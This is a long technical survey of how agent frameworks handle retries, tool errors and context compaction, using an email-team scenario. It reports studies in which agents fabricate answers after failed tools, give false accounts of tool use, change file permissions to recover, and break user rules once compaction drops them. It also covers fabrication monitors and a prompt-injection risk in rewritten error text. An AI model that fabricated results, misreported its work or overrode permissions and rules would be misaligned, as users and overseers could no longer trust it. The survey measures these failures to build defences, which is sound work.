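These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they depend heavily on the assumption that each attempt is independent. If the model always refuses the same 60 requests out of 100 and always accepts the other 40, retries leave the refusal rate at 60%. Real models probably fall between these two cases. The validator may also add a message saying the correct format is required, which could make a refusal more or less likely on the next attempt.

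A safety filter can have a similar effect without a validator. AgentChaos lists such filters among the causes of empty replies, which some programs, including NVIDIA's assistant, retry. Li, Xu, and Mansoor and colleagues measured duplicated actions rather than refusals. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues surveyed the error and retry handlers that agent frameworks supply and found no controlled evaluation of them. Their survey covered failed tool calls, so it doesn't show whether anyone has measured how retries affect refusals.

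## What does the model see when a tool fails?

After the last retry, or after the first failure if retries are off, the scaffold has to do something with the error. Suppose the email team has a directory tool that lists which addresses in a thread are outside the company, and the directory's server times out. The scaffold can respond in four ways:

| Response | What the model receives | Likely result for the email team |
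|---|---|---|
| Raise an exception | Nothing, because the run stops | Nobody gets a reply |
| Pass on the raw error | `TimeoutError` | The sender has to work out what to do |
| Pass on a rewritten message | "The directory is not responding. Ask the user which addresses are external." | The sender asks the user |
| Hide the failure | An empty list of outside addresses | The sender treats everyone as a colleague and writes to the supplier without asking |

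Code outside the framework can also hide an error. A tool's own code may catch the exception and return an empty list, or an outside service may mark an incomplete answer as a success. The framework then has no error to handle, whatever its settings.

### How errors reach the model

In LangGraph, `ToolNode` runs the tools, and its `handle_tool_errors` setting determines whether an exception becomes a message to the model or stops the run. Woo and colleagues list "Error:" as the standard opening of error messages from LangChain's and LangGraph's tool nodes, so these nodes pass at least some failures to the model as text.

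Bug reports show that other failures stopped the run. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read GitHub issues from LangChain, CrewAI and two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI. They kept 255 bugs that appeared only when the scaffold mishandled a particular model output. One common trigger was a tool call with an unexpected value, such as a missing argument, and its usual effect differed between projects:

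| Project | Reports with this trigger | Most common effect |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 12 | The run crashed (11) |
| CrewAI | 7 | A raw error appeared in the output (5) |
| Gemini-CLI | 29 | The agent kept retrying (13) |
| Codex | 14 | The agent kept retrying (6) |

LangChain's code often let the Python exception through, while CrewAI often returned it as the tool's output. In one CrewAI case, the model called a tool for questioning a coworker but left out the coworker's name. The resulting error, `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'`, does not indicate that a name is missing. In one Codex case, the model received neither a result nor an error. The scaffold killed a command that had timed out but kept waiting for output from a process the command had started, which was still running.

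The counts are small, and the reports go back to the start of each project's issue tracker, so some describe code that the developers have since replaced. The LangChain reports also do not show what LangGraph does, and the study does not cover AutoGen. A researcher can check any of the three frameworks by making a tool fail on purpose in the installed version and reading the next message the model receives.

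### The same error in five forms

Woo and colleagues tested whether the delivery of an error changes what a model does next. They used temporary errors, where the right action is to repeat the call, fixable errors, where the model should correct a value, and permanent errors, where it should stop and tell the user. For each kind they wrote one sentence of advice stating the right action. They then compared five forms of delivery:

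| Form | Failed call stays in the history? | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Nothing |
| Advice in the result | Yes | Advice after the error text |
| Rewritten request | No | A note with the error and advice, normally at the end of the user's earlier message |
| Added message | Yes | The same note, in a new user message |
| Replacement message | No | The same note, in a new user message |

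Their first study compared the first three forms, along with a note that contained no advice. It gave six open models 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as a flight-status lookup. These are the shares of cases in which each model took the right action:

| Model | Temporary error: original | Temporary: advice in the result | Temporary: rewritten request | Permanent error: original | Permanent: rewritten request |
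|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the original error, five of the six models usually gave up on a call that would have worked the second time. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always called the tool again, even when the error was permanent. Qwen3-8B went from never repeating the call to always repeating it when the error appeared in the user's message. A researcher who tested only the original form would miss this change and might describe Qwen3-8B as cautious and Llama as persistent.

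The advice names the right action, so these scores measure whether a model follows advice rather than whether it can diagnose an error. The wording alone does not explain the results, because Qwen3-8B followed the same advice in 8% of cases in one form and in all cases in the other. Moving the error without adding advice reduced how often the models stopped after permanent errors, from 100% in the original form to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60% for Qwen3-8B.

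The best form differs between models because they rely on different parts of the history. In follow-up tests, Llama-3.1-8B needed to see its own failed call and then a new user message in order to stop. With both, it stopped after 59 of 60 permanent errors. When the researchers removed the failed call, it never stopped, even with an explicit instruction not to call any tool again. These tests show which parts of the conversation affect whether Llama stops, but not why.

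A second study covered 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and included the two forms that use a new user message. Models took the right action more often with the added message than with the rewritten request, by 3.9 percentage points in the smaller group and 5.3 in the larger. But without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the difference was −0.1 points in the smaller group and −0.2 in the larger. Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with the added message. A framework that used one form for every model would therefore favour some models over others in a comparison.

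The team fixed its plans before collecting the data but publicly registered only the plan for the smaller models in the second study. All runs used the model's most likely output at each step, so the results may differ under the random sampling that many applications use.

### A recovery layer on two benchmarks

Woo and colleagues then built the added message into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, as a recovery layer. The layer has to identify an error from its wording and select the advice itself. They tested the same engine with the layer on and off, using ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool tasks from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The layer raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion.

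Among the smaller models, the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3% after temporary errors but only from 48.3% to 51.0% after permanent ones. A model had to call the failed tool at least twice to pass a run with a temporary error, as the advice recommends, and had to stop calling tools to pass one with a permanent error, whether or not it had finished the task. The gain is therefore in how the models responded to errors, and only partly in how much work they completed.

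The layer gave correct advice for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and wrong advice for 3.9%. It gave no advice for the rest because it recognized too little of the error. A program that had exact information about each injected fault, and put its advice in the tool's result, scored 16.8 points higher than the layer with the smaller models and 18.5 points higher with the larger ones. Accurate information about the fault may therefore matter more than where the message appears.

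On the other benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the layer made no measurable difference (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger). Loud/Quiet scores the final state of a long task, and correcting the agent's response at one step may not change how the task ends. The layer also gives no advice when a tool is missing, one of the benchmark's three explicit errors.

In a small test, a coding agent had to write a file based on data from a service that refused access. With the layer on, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote the file. With the layer off, it wrote a file with made-up results in 5 of 12 runs.

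These experiments used the team's own engine, so they do not measure any framework's default. LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Claude Code all let developers change what a model receives after a tool error. Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of such handlers, and their survey lists none from AutoGen or CrewAI. No one has yet measured how much the three frameworks' default error handling affects failures, let alone harm.

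### Errors without an error message

A model can respond to an error only if something in the result reveals it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice errors and introduced the Loud/Quiet benchmark, which has 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and a file system. Each faulted run contained one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a result in the right format with the wrong content. Wrong content could be, for example, a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing. A language model judged from each agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

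The six models reported a problem in 91.3% of runs where the tool returned an explicit error and in 58.8% of runs where it returned a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often they detected the wrong value. Asking two of the models to check every result did not improve detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts.

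Wrong values hardly affected the final state of the services. It matched that of a fault-free run in 60.4% of cases, while two fault-free runs matched each other in only 63.3%. But an agent that reads a wrong number and reports it to the user leaves the services unchanged, so a benchmark that checks only the final state would miss the false report.

Zhu and colleagues found that recovery rates on ToolMaze were 37.15% lower for hidden failures than for explicit ones. Fault tolerance also improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task performance, so a more capable model may not close the gap.

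Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested whether a model admits that it has no answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made every tool call return something unusable. A response counted as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or blamed an invented restriction, such as a privacy policy. Under a prompt instructing the model to base its answer on the tool's value, the rates were:

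| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, marked as an error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Every fault below the first row arrived with the status "ok". The overall rate was 14.1%, but it depends on the mix of faults, and the six hidden types alone averaged 18.8%. Repeating the unreadable characters as if they were the balance counts as dishonest here, although it would mislead a user less than an invented balance.

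The prompts that frameworks supply are defaults too. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. With CrewAI's prompt, 24.67% of responses were dishonest. That test replayed a single turn, while the 14.1% came from a live loop, so the two results are not directly comparable. The test also used CrewAI's prompt without its error-handling code.

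Dishonest responses became less common when a short addition to the prompt required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. Under the original prompt, they fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Under CrewAI's prompt, they fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on questions from subject areas that the researchers had not used to choose the wording. When the addition to the original prompt instead told the model to verify the result but gave it no failure status to report, 6.54% of responses were still dishonest. Part of the improvement seems to come from giving the model an approved alternative to answering.

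### When the result is partly right

When a tool fails during a longer task, an agent can find another source, repeat the call or build an answer from whatever it has. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied this with 30 multi-step tasks on real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine types of fault, designed every task with another way to finish, and compared each final answer with the correct one. A run is an honest failure if the agent reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result.

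| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

These rates cover 2,100 runs with faults. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a test that reported only correct answers would miss the largest difference between them.

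Agents fabricated most often when a tool returned partial results, in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750.

To check that the content of the result caused the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a plain denial. The difference between partial data and a denial was 25 percentage points for DeepSeek but only about 4 for Llama-3.1-8B. This is direct evidence that the form of a tool error changes how often agents fabricate answers.

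In the two fabrication studies, shortened results were the least harmful hidden fault for Sethi and colleagues and the most harmful for Kaynar and colleagues. The findings differ because of what remained after the results were shortened. A model has no balance to report when a bank record ends before it, but it can still report a total from half a sales table. An empty list of outside addresses is closer to the sales table, because it looks like a complete answer to the sender's question.

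Kaynar and colleagues also tried a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a monitor. Once an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent advice. Before the agent submitted its answer, code checked whether the answer's values appeared in the tool results and recalculated simple totals. The monitor then checked whether the answer addressed the original question. In an earlier version, the monitor was only asked whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

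The finished monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped less with partial results, where fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. Those results contain no error to trigger the monitor, and it took no action in 224 of the 324 runs with that fault. The code's checks do not help much either, because a total computed from the visible rows matches the rows the agent received. An instruction never to fabricate reduced overall fabrication to 13.7% but did not reduce it on partial results.

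### Warning the model or withholding the result

A scaffold can sometimes detect a hidden error by making extra requests. It can then either warn the model or withhold the result. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) compared these two responses in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They first tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from a service. Eleven returned a plausible but wrong result for at least one small mistake in a request. Ten of those ignored a misspelled filter and counted every record, giving counts up to 691 times too high.

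For the main experiment, agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, while the catalogue's server made such errors on every call. The scaffold checked each count with simple arithmetic. The number of emails from outside the company plus the number from inside should equal the number of all emails. If the service ignores the filter, the first count is already the total, and the sum usually comes out too large. Seven open models gave these results:

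| What the scaffold did after a failed check | Wrong answers with a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32% and 87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% | 19% and 87% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% and 59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0% and 3.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone barely changed the answers, even though 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. Allowing models to say that the count was unknown helped, as the failure status did for Sethi and colleagues. This permission worked only in combination with the check, because nothing in the result itself looked wrong. Withholding the count made the outcome depend much less on which model was used. The version that withheld counts also added a checklist to the prompt, but the checklist alone left 72.3% of answers wrong.

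More recent models varied just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulted runs without a check, 11.3% with a warning and none when the scaffold withheld the count. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the warning raised wrong answers from 59.0% to 63.2%, and withholding the count reduced them to 1.4%.

With the safer setting, correct answers in faulted runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents mostly reported that they could not determine the count. The check also misses some errors. On six fault types that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing the method, the scaffold, tested without a model, still released wrong counts in 24.5% of cases, down from 61.1%.

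### Results from tools that never ran

Chen and colleagues collected 255 bugs, and the most common symptom was a silent error, in which the agent seems to work normally but its result is wrong. They found 108 of these, including 14 of CrewAI's 36 bugs and 5 of LangChain's 47. The model had ignored an instruction in half of the silent errors and had made a false statement about what it had done or seen in another 18, so most did not begin with a failed tool. One CrewAI agent returned what looked like web search results although its search tool had never run.

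A parsing rule in the scaffold can prevent a tool call from running. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The scaffold asked models to write tool calls and final answers as text. If a model wrote both in one reply, the scaffold accepted the answer and skipped the call. This explained 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model ran no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this scaffold and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

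### False answers and harm to other people

Woo and colleagues scored the agent's next action and its success on benchmarks. Kraishan recorded whether agents noticed faults and what state they left the services in. Kaynar, Sethi and Dip, each with colleagues, measured whether answers were true. A false answer can hurt the user who relies on it, but it harms others only if a person or another agent acts on it. None of these experiments counted violations of a standing constraint or harm to people outside the task.

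Successful recovery can be harmful. The testbed built by Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This counts as recovery in the test because nobody had locked the file for a reason. On a company's server, unlocking a file that the agent isn't allowed to read could be a security breach, and a recovery benchmark would still count it as a success.

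Rewritten error messages also carry risks. A model advised to try again may repeat an action that had already worked. The added message also copies the tool's error text into a user message, which models usually give more authority than a tool's output. An attacker who controls the tool could put instructions in that text. Woo and colleagues point out both risks but did not measure them.

For the email team, the default could affect the violation rate. Suppose the directory fails in 10 of 100 runs, each with a supplier in the thread. If the framework raises an exception, those 10 runs end before anyone writes to the supplier. If the sender receives an empty list, all 10 could end in a violation, raising the rate by as much as 10 percentage points. An experiment could test this by making the directory fail in every run, changing only what the sender receives, and counting the emails that reach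 outsiders without approval.

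## What happens to an instruction when old messages are cut or summarized?

In a long run, compaction can remove the user's instruction to ask before writing to the supplier from the model's input. The sender may then write without asking, even if the directory tool works and the sender knows exactly who the supplier is.

### Three ways to shorten a history

Suppose the email team has answered six colleagues and has just drafted its reply to the supplier. The history has 19 messages, and the scaffold has to shorten it before the next model call:

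| No. | Message | Keep the newest four | Keep the first and the newest three | Summarize all but the newest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User: ask me before sending anything outside the company | Cut | Kept | Summarized |
| 2 | User: reply to everyone in the delivery thread who is waiting | Cut | Cut | Summarized |
| 3 | Text of the thread | Cut | Cut | Summarized |
| 4–15 | Drafts and replies to colleagues | Cut | Cut | Summarized |
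| 16 | Confirmation of the sixth reply | Kept | Cut | Summarized |
| 17 | Writer: two colleagues and the supplier are still waiting | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 18 | The supplier's latest email | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 19 | Writer: draft reply to the supplier | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Truncation that keeps only the newest messages removes the rule first, because the user gave it first. It also removes the request in message 2, but the sender can work out the task from the four remaining messages, which show a finished draft and a supplier waiting for it. Nothing in them implies that the user wanted to approve the draft. Each step of a task adds evidence of that task to the history, but a standing constraint may leave no evidence until it applies.

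LangChain's *Short-term memory* includes sample code that deletes the two oldest messages whenever there are more than two. In the example, the user gives the name Bob, asks for a poem about cats and then asks the agent for the user's name. The agent replies, "I don't know your name - you haven't told me!" The model has no sign that anything is missing, so it makes a false statement about the conversation instead of reporting a gap.

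Keeping the first message and the newest ones saves the rule in message 1 but loses the request in message 2, so the team may fail to answer the last two colleagues. If the user had put both instructions in the first message, both would be kept, but a rule the user added halfway through the run would not. Another LangChain example keeps the first message and the last three or four, and its agent can still give Bob's name.

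A third example, in LangChain's *Memory*, keeps only the newest 128 tokens. It appears under the same heading, "Trim messages", as the example that keeps the first message. If a paper reports only that its agents trimmed old messages, readers can't tell whether the agents still had the first instruction.

With summarization, whether an instruction is kept depends on what the summarizing model writes. One summary of messages 1 to 16 might read, "The team is answering a thread about a late delivery. Six colleagues have their replies." This is accurate and enough to continue the work, but it omits the rule that the user must approve any email to an outside address. Another summary might include that rule. A third might say only that the user wants care with outside addresses, which the sender could satisfy by wording an email politely, without asking for approval.

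The sample summarizer in LangChain's guide prompts the model to summarize the conversation, but the prompt does not mention rules. The summarizer then deletes all but the two newest messages. The next time it runs, it prompts the model to extend the existing summary with the new messages. If the first summary leaves out a rule from the deleted messages, that rule is lost unless somebody states it again.

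In a guide for developers, OpenAI recommends trimming old messages when recent steps matter far more than distant ones. It says one advantage of summaries is that they preserve earlier requirements.

### What the frameworks do by default

| Framework or agent | When the history grows long | What the developer can choose instead |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Summarizes once the history exceeds the context window | Stop with an error |
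| AutoGen, `AssistantAgent` | Keeps sending the full history | Send the newest messages, by number or by tokens |
| LangGraph | Shortens nothing by itself | Trim, delete or summarize in the developer's own graph |
| LangChain, `create_agent` | Shortens nothing by itself | Add middleware that trims, deletes or summarizes |

Of the three frameworks, only CrewAI shortens the history by default, through the setting `respect_context_window`. CrewAI says the summary keeps key information but doesn't define which information is key. The documentation for version 1.14.3 also gives summarization as the default. But *Customize Agents* describes the same setting as a sliding context window, which would normally mean dropping the oldest messages. That page still gives 25 as the default for `max_iter`, so it may be partly out of date. The warning CrewAI prints when the context limit is reached mentions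 summarizing, which supports the description of the setting as summarization.

CrewAI's releases have also changed when and how it summarizes messages. According to CrewAI's changelog, version 1.15.18 set the context window of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to one million tokens. If the earlier figure was smaller, as the fix implies, the same program now starts summarizing later. Version 1.15.17 changed how CrewAI splits single messages that are too long. A study therefore needs to give the exact CrewAI version it used.

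AutoGen's default context is unbounded, so the model receives the whole conversation, according to Microsoft. Developers can instead use `BufferedChatCompletionContext`, which keeps only the newest messages. Microsoft's *autogen_core.model_context* lists no default size for it, so the developer has to choose one, and Microsoft's examples use five messages. Each agent has its own context, so in the email team, the writer could still have the rule when the sender, which controls the email tool, has lost it.

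In LangGraph, the node that calls the model determines which messages the model receives. If a developer passes on the whole list, LangGraph doesn't shorten it, and LangChain warns that a history too long for the context window can cause errors or lost context. Under the defaults of AutoGen and LangGraph, a very long run is therefore more likely to fail than to continue without the instruction. Many developers start cutting or summarizing messages before that point, because long histories are slow and expensive to process and models often handle them poorly.

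According to LangChain, its ready-made summarization middleware keeps the newest 20 messages by default. The middleware has no default trigger, according to LangChain's *create summarization middleware*, so a developer who adds it without choosing a threshold should see no summaries. The version for Deep Agents sets its own thresholds, based on the model's input limit where that is available. If the model provider rejects a request as too long, this version summarizes the history and tries again. Unlike a retry that repeats an identical request, this second attempt may lack an instruction that was in the first.

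The two versions also leave different records. LangChain's middleware replaces the old messages in the saved state, while the Deep Agents version leaves them there and shortens only what it sends to the model. The summarization node in LangMem, LangChain's memory library, also writes the shortened history to a separate list, according to LangChain's *Short Term Memory API Reference*. When the old messages stay in the saved state and the sender emails the supplier without asking, a researcher who opens those messages will find the rule at the top and could wrongly conclude that the model read it and ignored it.

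### Violations before and after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each run began with a rule, continued with harmless work until the history was long enough to compact, and ended with a request that the rule forbade. The request included all the information the agent needed, and the agent had to respond with a single tool call. No tool actually ran, but a program checked the call and counted a violation if running it would have had the forbidden effect, such as sending an email to an address outside the company.

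The rule was part of the conversation, for instance as a user's instruction or an entry in the agent's memory. It was not in the system message, a separate block of instructions that a developer normally places before the conversation. With *v* as the probability of a violation, Chen defines Governance Decay as:

```
decay = v(compacted history + request) − v(full history + request)
```

The main experiment had seven models, nine tasks and three repetitions, or 189 runs under each condition. Seven conditions brought the total to 1,323 runs. These are the violation rates for three of the conditions:

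| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full history | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

All seven models obeyed the rule in every run while the full history still contained it. After compaction, violations rose from zero to 30%, compared with 47% when there had never been a rule, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. A researcher who tested only short conversations would have found no difference in how well the models followed the rule.

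DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never received it. Chen suggests that the summary leaves out the rule while making the pending task seem normal. But each model's rate in each condition comes from 27 runs, and the differences of six runs for DeepSeek and three for Kimi could be due to chance.

The overall effect is much better supported. In a larger experiment with 1,080 runs across five of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43). The interval is about as wide as 270 independent runs would give, so it does not account for the choice of the nine tasks. Other rules might be easier or harder to lose. Newer models have also replaced some of those tested, and LangChain's current examples use Claude Sonnet 5.

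The rise was very uneven across the tasks:

| Rule | Kind | Rise in violations, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Local policy | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Local policy | 62 |
| Do not send status reports by email | Local policy | 43 |
| Buy nothing above $100 | Local policy | 43 |
| Change databases only in the approved region | Local policy | 33 |
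| Do not delete production data | General norm | 14 |
| Do not read a secret login key | General norm | 10 |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | General norm | 0 |
| Do not switch off audit logs | General norm | 0 |

After compaction, violations of local policies rose by 50 points on average and violations of general norms by 6. Models often refuse to disclose private data or delete a production database because of their training, which compaction doesn't change. But a model can't learn from training that one company limits purchases to $100, so that rule has an effect only while it is in the context window. A safety benchmark of requests that any model should refuse would therefore show little of compaction's effect.

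### Did the missing rule cause the violations?

Besides affecting the rule, compaction removes most of the earlier work and makes the final request a larger part of what the model reads. To separate these effects, Chen first had a language model judge whether each compacted history still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 runs where it had been lost and in none of the 90 where it had survived. These runs include some with deliberate attempts to make compaction remove the rule. Such attempts raised violations in models that ordinary compaction had barely affected, and the remedies did not always work against them.

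A simple keyword search on all seven models gave a similar split, 1% and 43%, and agreed with the judge on 83% of the runs that both scored. In a second check, on 81 runs, three judges from different model families voted on each history, and the results were 0% and 40%. One of the three marked every history as having lost the rule, so its votes did not help tell the histories apart.

This is still a correlation, because a summary that omits the rule may be worse in other ways too. Chen therefore edited the summary itself, in a test with GLM-5.1:

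| What GLM-5.1 received | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Full history of 5,900 tokens, with the rule | 0% |
| Summary without the rule | 60% |
| The same summary with the rule restored | 0% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the rule is present, so the missing rule caused the violations in this test. The first row shows that GLM could follow the rule in a longer text, although 5,900 tokens is less than 1% of a million-token window. Other evidence is needed to show whether models also follow instructions less reliably in much longer tasks.

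In the main experiment GLM had never broken a rule after compaction, yet here it did so in 60% of runs. It had apparently been safe because its own summaries kept the rule. Chen tested this by giving the summaries of three models to each of the three as agents, using only the five local policies and 15 runs per combination. The averages in this table are calculated from Chen's nine figures:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent | Average |
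|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Average | 55% | 38% | 29% | |

Changing the summarizer moved the average violation rate by up to 51 points, and changing the agent moved it by up to 26. Chen is right that violations depend on the summarizer, but the claim that they don't depend on the agent is too strong. With DeepSeek as the summarizer, violations ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent.

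The model that runs the agent often differs from the one that writes the summaries, since summarizing is routine work that developers can give to a cheaper model. A sample program from LangChain runs the agent on GPT-6.1 Sol and has GPT-5.4-mini write the summaries. In Chen's main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini broke the rule in 41% of runs after compaction. A paper that used such a program and reported its results under "GPT-6.1 Sol" would omit the model that may have influenced the results more.

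### How the amount and method of compaction matter

Chen set a tight word limit for compaction so that keeping the rule left less room for the task. The 30% is therefore not an estimate for a typical agent. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Violations rose from 7% to 28% overall, and from 20% to 65% for DeepSeek.

Chen argues that real systems fall towards the aggressive end of the range because developers compact early to save money, reportedly after only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens in some cases. That may be true of systems whose threshold was chosen to reduce cost, but CrewAI by default waits until the context window is full. LangMem's node budgets 256 tokens for a summary by default, or roughly 190 words, which is in the milder half of Chen's range. According to LangChain, however, the node does not enforce this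 budget unless the developer also limits the summarizing model's output. LangChain's example limits that output to 128 tokens.

Chen also compared four methods of compaction:

| Method | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Keep only the newest messages | 38% |
| Hierarchical compaction | 36% |
| Summarize with a language model | 26% |
| Keep the oldest and the newest messages | 0% |

Summaries preserved more than plain truncation, consistent with OpenAI's guide, but by only 12 points. Keeping the oldest messages worked perfectly because the rule was always among them. In a real conversation, the user may add a rule at any point, and this method would then do no better than keeping the newest messages.

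Violations rose with repeated compaction, from 0% with none to 78% after four rounds. An agent that works for days may go through many more rounds, and each new summary is based partly on the last one. Violations also rose in other languages, by 42 points in Chinese and 22 in Spanish.

### Tests on parts of real frameworks

The experiments above used Chen's own scaffold. Chen then repeated the test with components from two of the three frameworks and from LangMem, with 20 runs for each model:

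| Component | Model | Violations after compaction | Does it act by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph with a summarization step | DeepSeek-V4 | 65% | No, the developer adds the step |
| LangMem's summarization node | DeepSeek-V4 | 95% | No, the developer adds the node |
| LangMem's summarization node | GLM-5.1 | 70% | No, the developer adds the node |
| AutoGen's buffered context | DeepSeek-V4 | 100% | No, the developer replaces the default |
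| CrewAI's automatic summarization | None | Not tested | Yes |

For the LangGraph test, Chen also gives the rate before compaction, which was 0%. Developers have to choose every component that Chen tested. CrewAI's summarization, the only one that runs without being chosen, was not part of the study. Chen's results therefore show that widely available components can remove a rule and that agents then break it, but not that this happens in any of the three frameworks under default settings.

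CrewAI's default could be better or worse than these components. It starts summarizing late, so a short run is unlikely to lose anything. By then, the history is as long as the model can read, so the summary may have to condense far more text than in Chen's tests. A direct test would turn on `respect_context_window`, place a rule at the start of a CrewAI run, fill the context window of a model with a small window, and count violations.

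These figures also aren't enough to rank the frameworks. With 20 runs, a rate of 65% has a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 82%. The AutoGen test used truncation and the others used summaries, although a developer can truncate in LangGraph too. AutoGen's 100% is largely due to its buffer, which always drops the rule once enough messages follow it. The experiment also showed that, once the rule was gone, DeepSeek carried out the forbidden request every time.

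More surprisingly, GLM broke the rule in 70% of runs with LangMem's node. After ordinary compaction in Chen's scaffold, using its own summaries, it broke the rule in 0% of runs in the main experiment and 7% in the test that exchanged summaries between models. The components come with their own prompts and length limits, which may matter as much as the model that writes the summary. Chen also gave a prewritten summary to an agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the agent broke the rule in 35% of runs. That test didn't use OpenAI's own compaction, so it shows only how the agent responds to a bad summary.

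### Keeping the rule in place

The simplest remedy is to put the rule in the system message, if the framework protects that message from compaction. Chen delivered the same five local policies to three models in different ways and then compacted the history:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 |
| User's instruction | 50 |
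| Entry in the agent's memory | 45 |
| Output of a tool | 33 |

Several of the components protect the system message. LangMem's node doesn't summarize it. According to the forum thread *Summarization Middleware*, LangChain's middleware reads only the conversation, and LangChain adds the system message when it calls the model. The sample agent in Microsoft's *Model Context* stores the system message separately from the buffer and puts it at the start of every request. Chen notes that Microsoft's newer Agent Framework also preserves it.

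The protection can fail if developers write their own code. LangChain's sample function for deleting messages removes the first two entries in the list, whatever they contain. A LangGraph developer who keeps the system message in that list would lose it.

The email team's user gives the rule during the conversation, after the developer has written the system message, so the program would have to notice the rule and copy it into that message. Chen proposes a similar method called Constraint Pinning, which works on rules from any source. The scaffold copies each rule into a separate store that compaction cannot alter. After every compaction, the scaffold puts the rule's exact wording back into the history and checks that the rule still follows from what the model will read.

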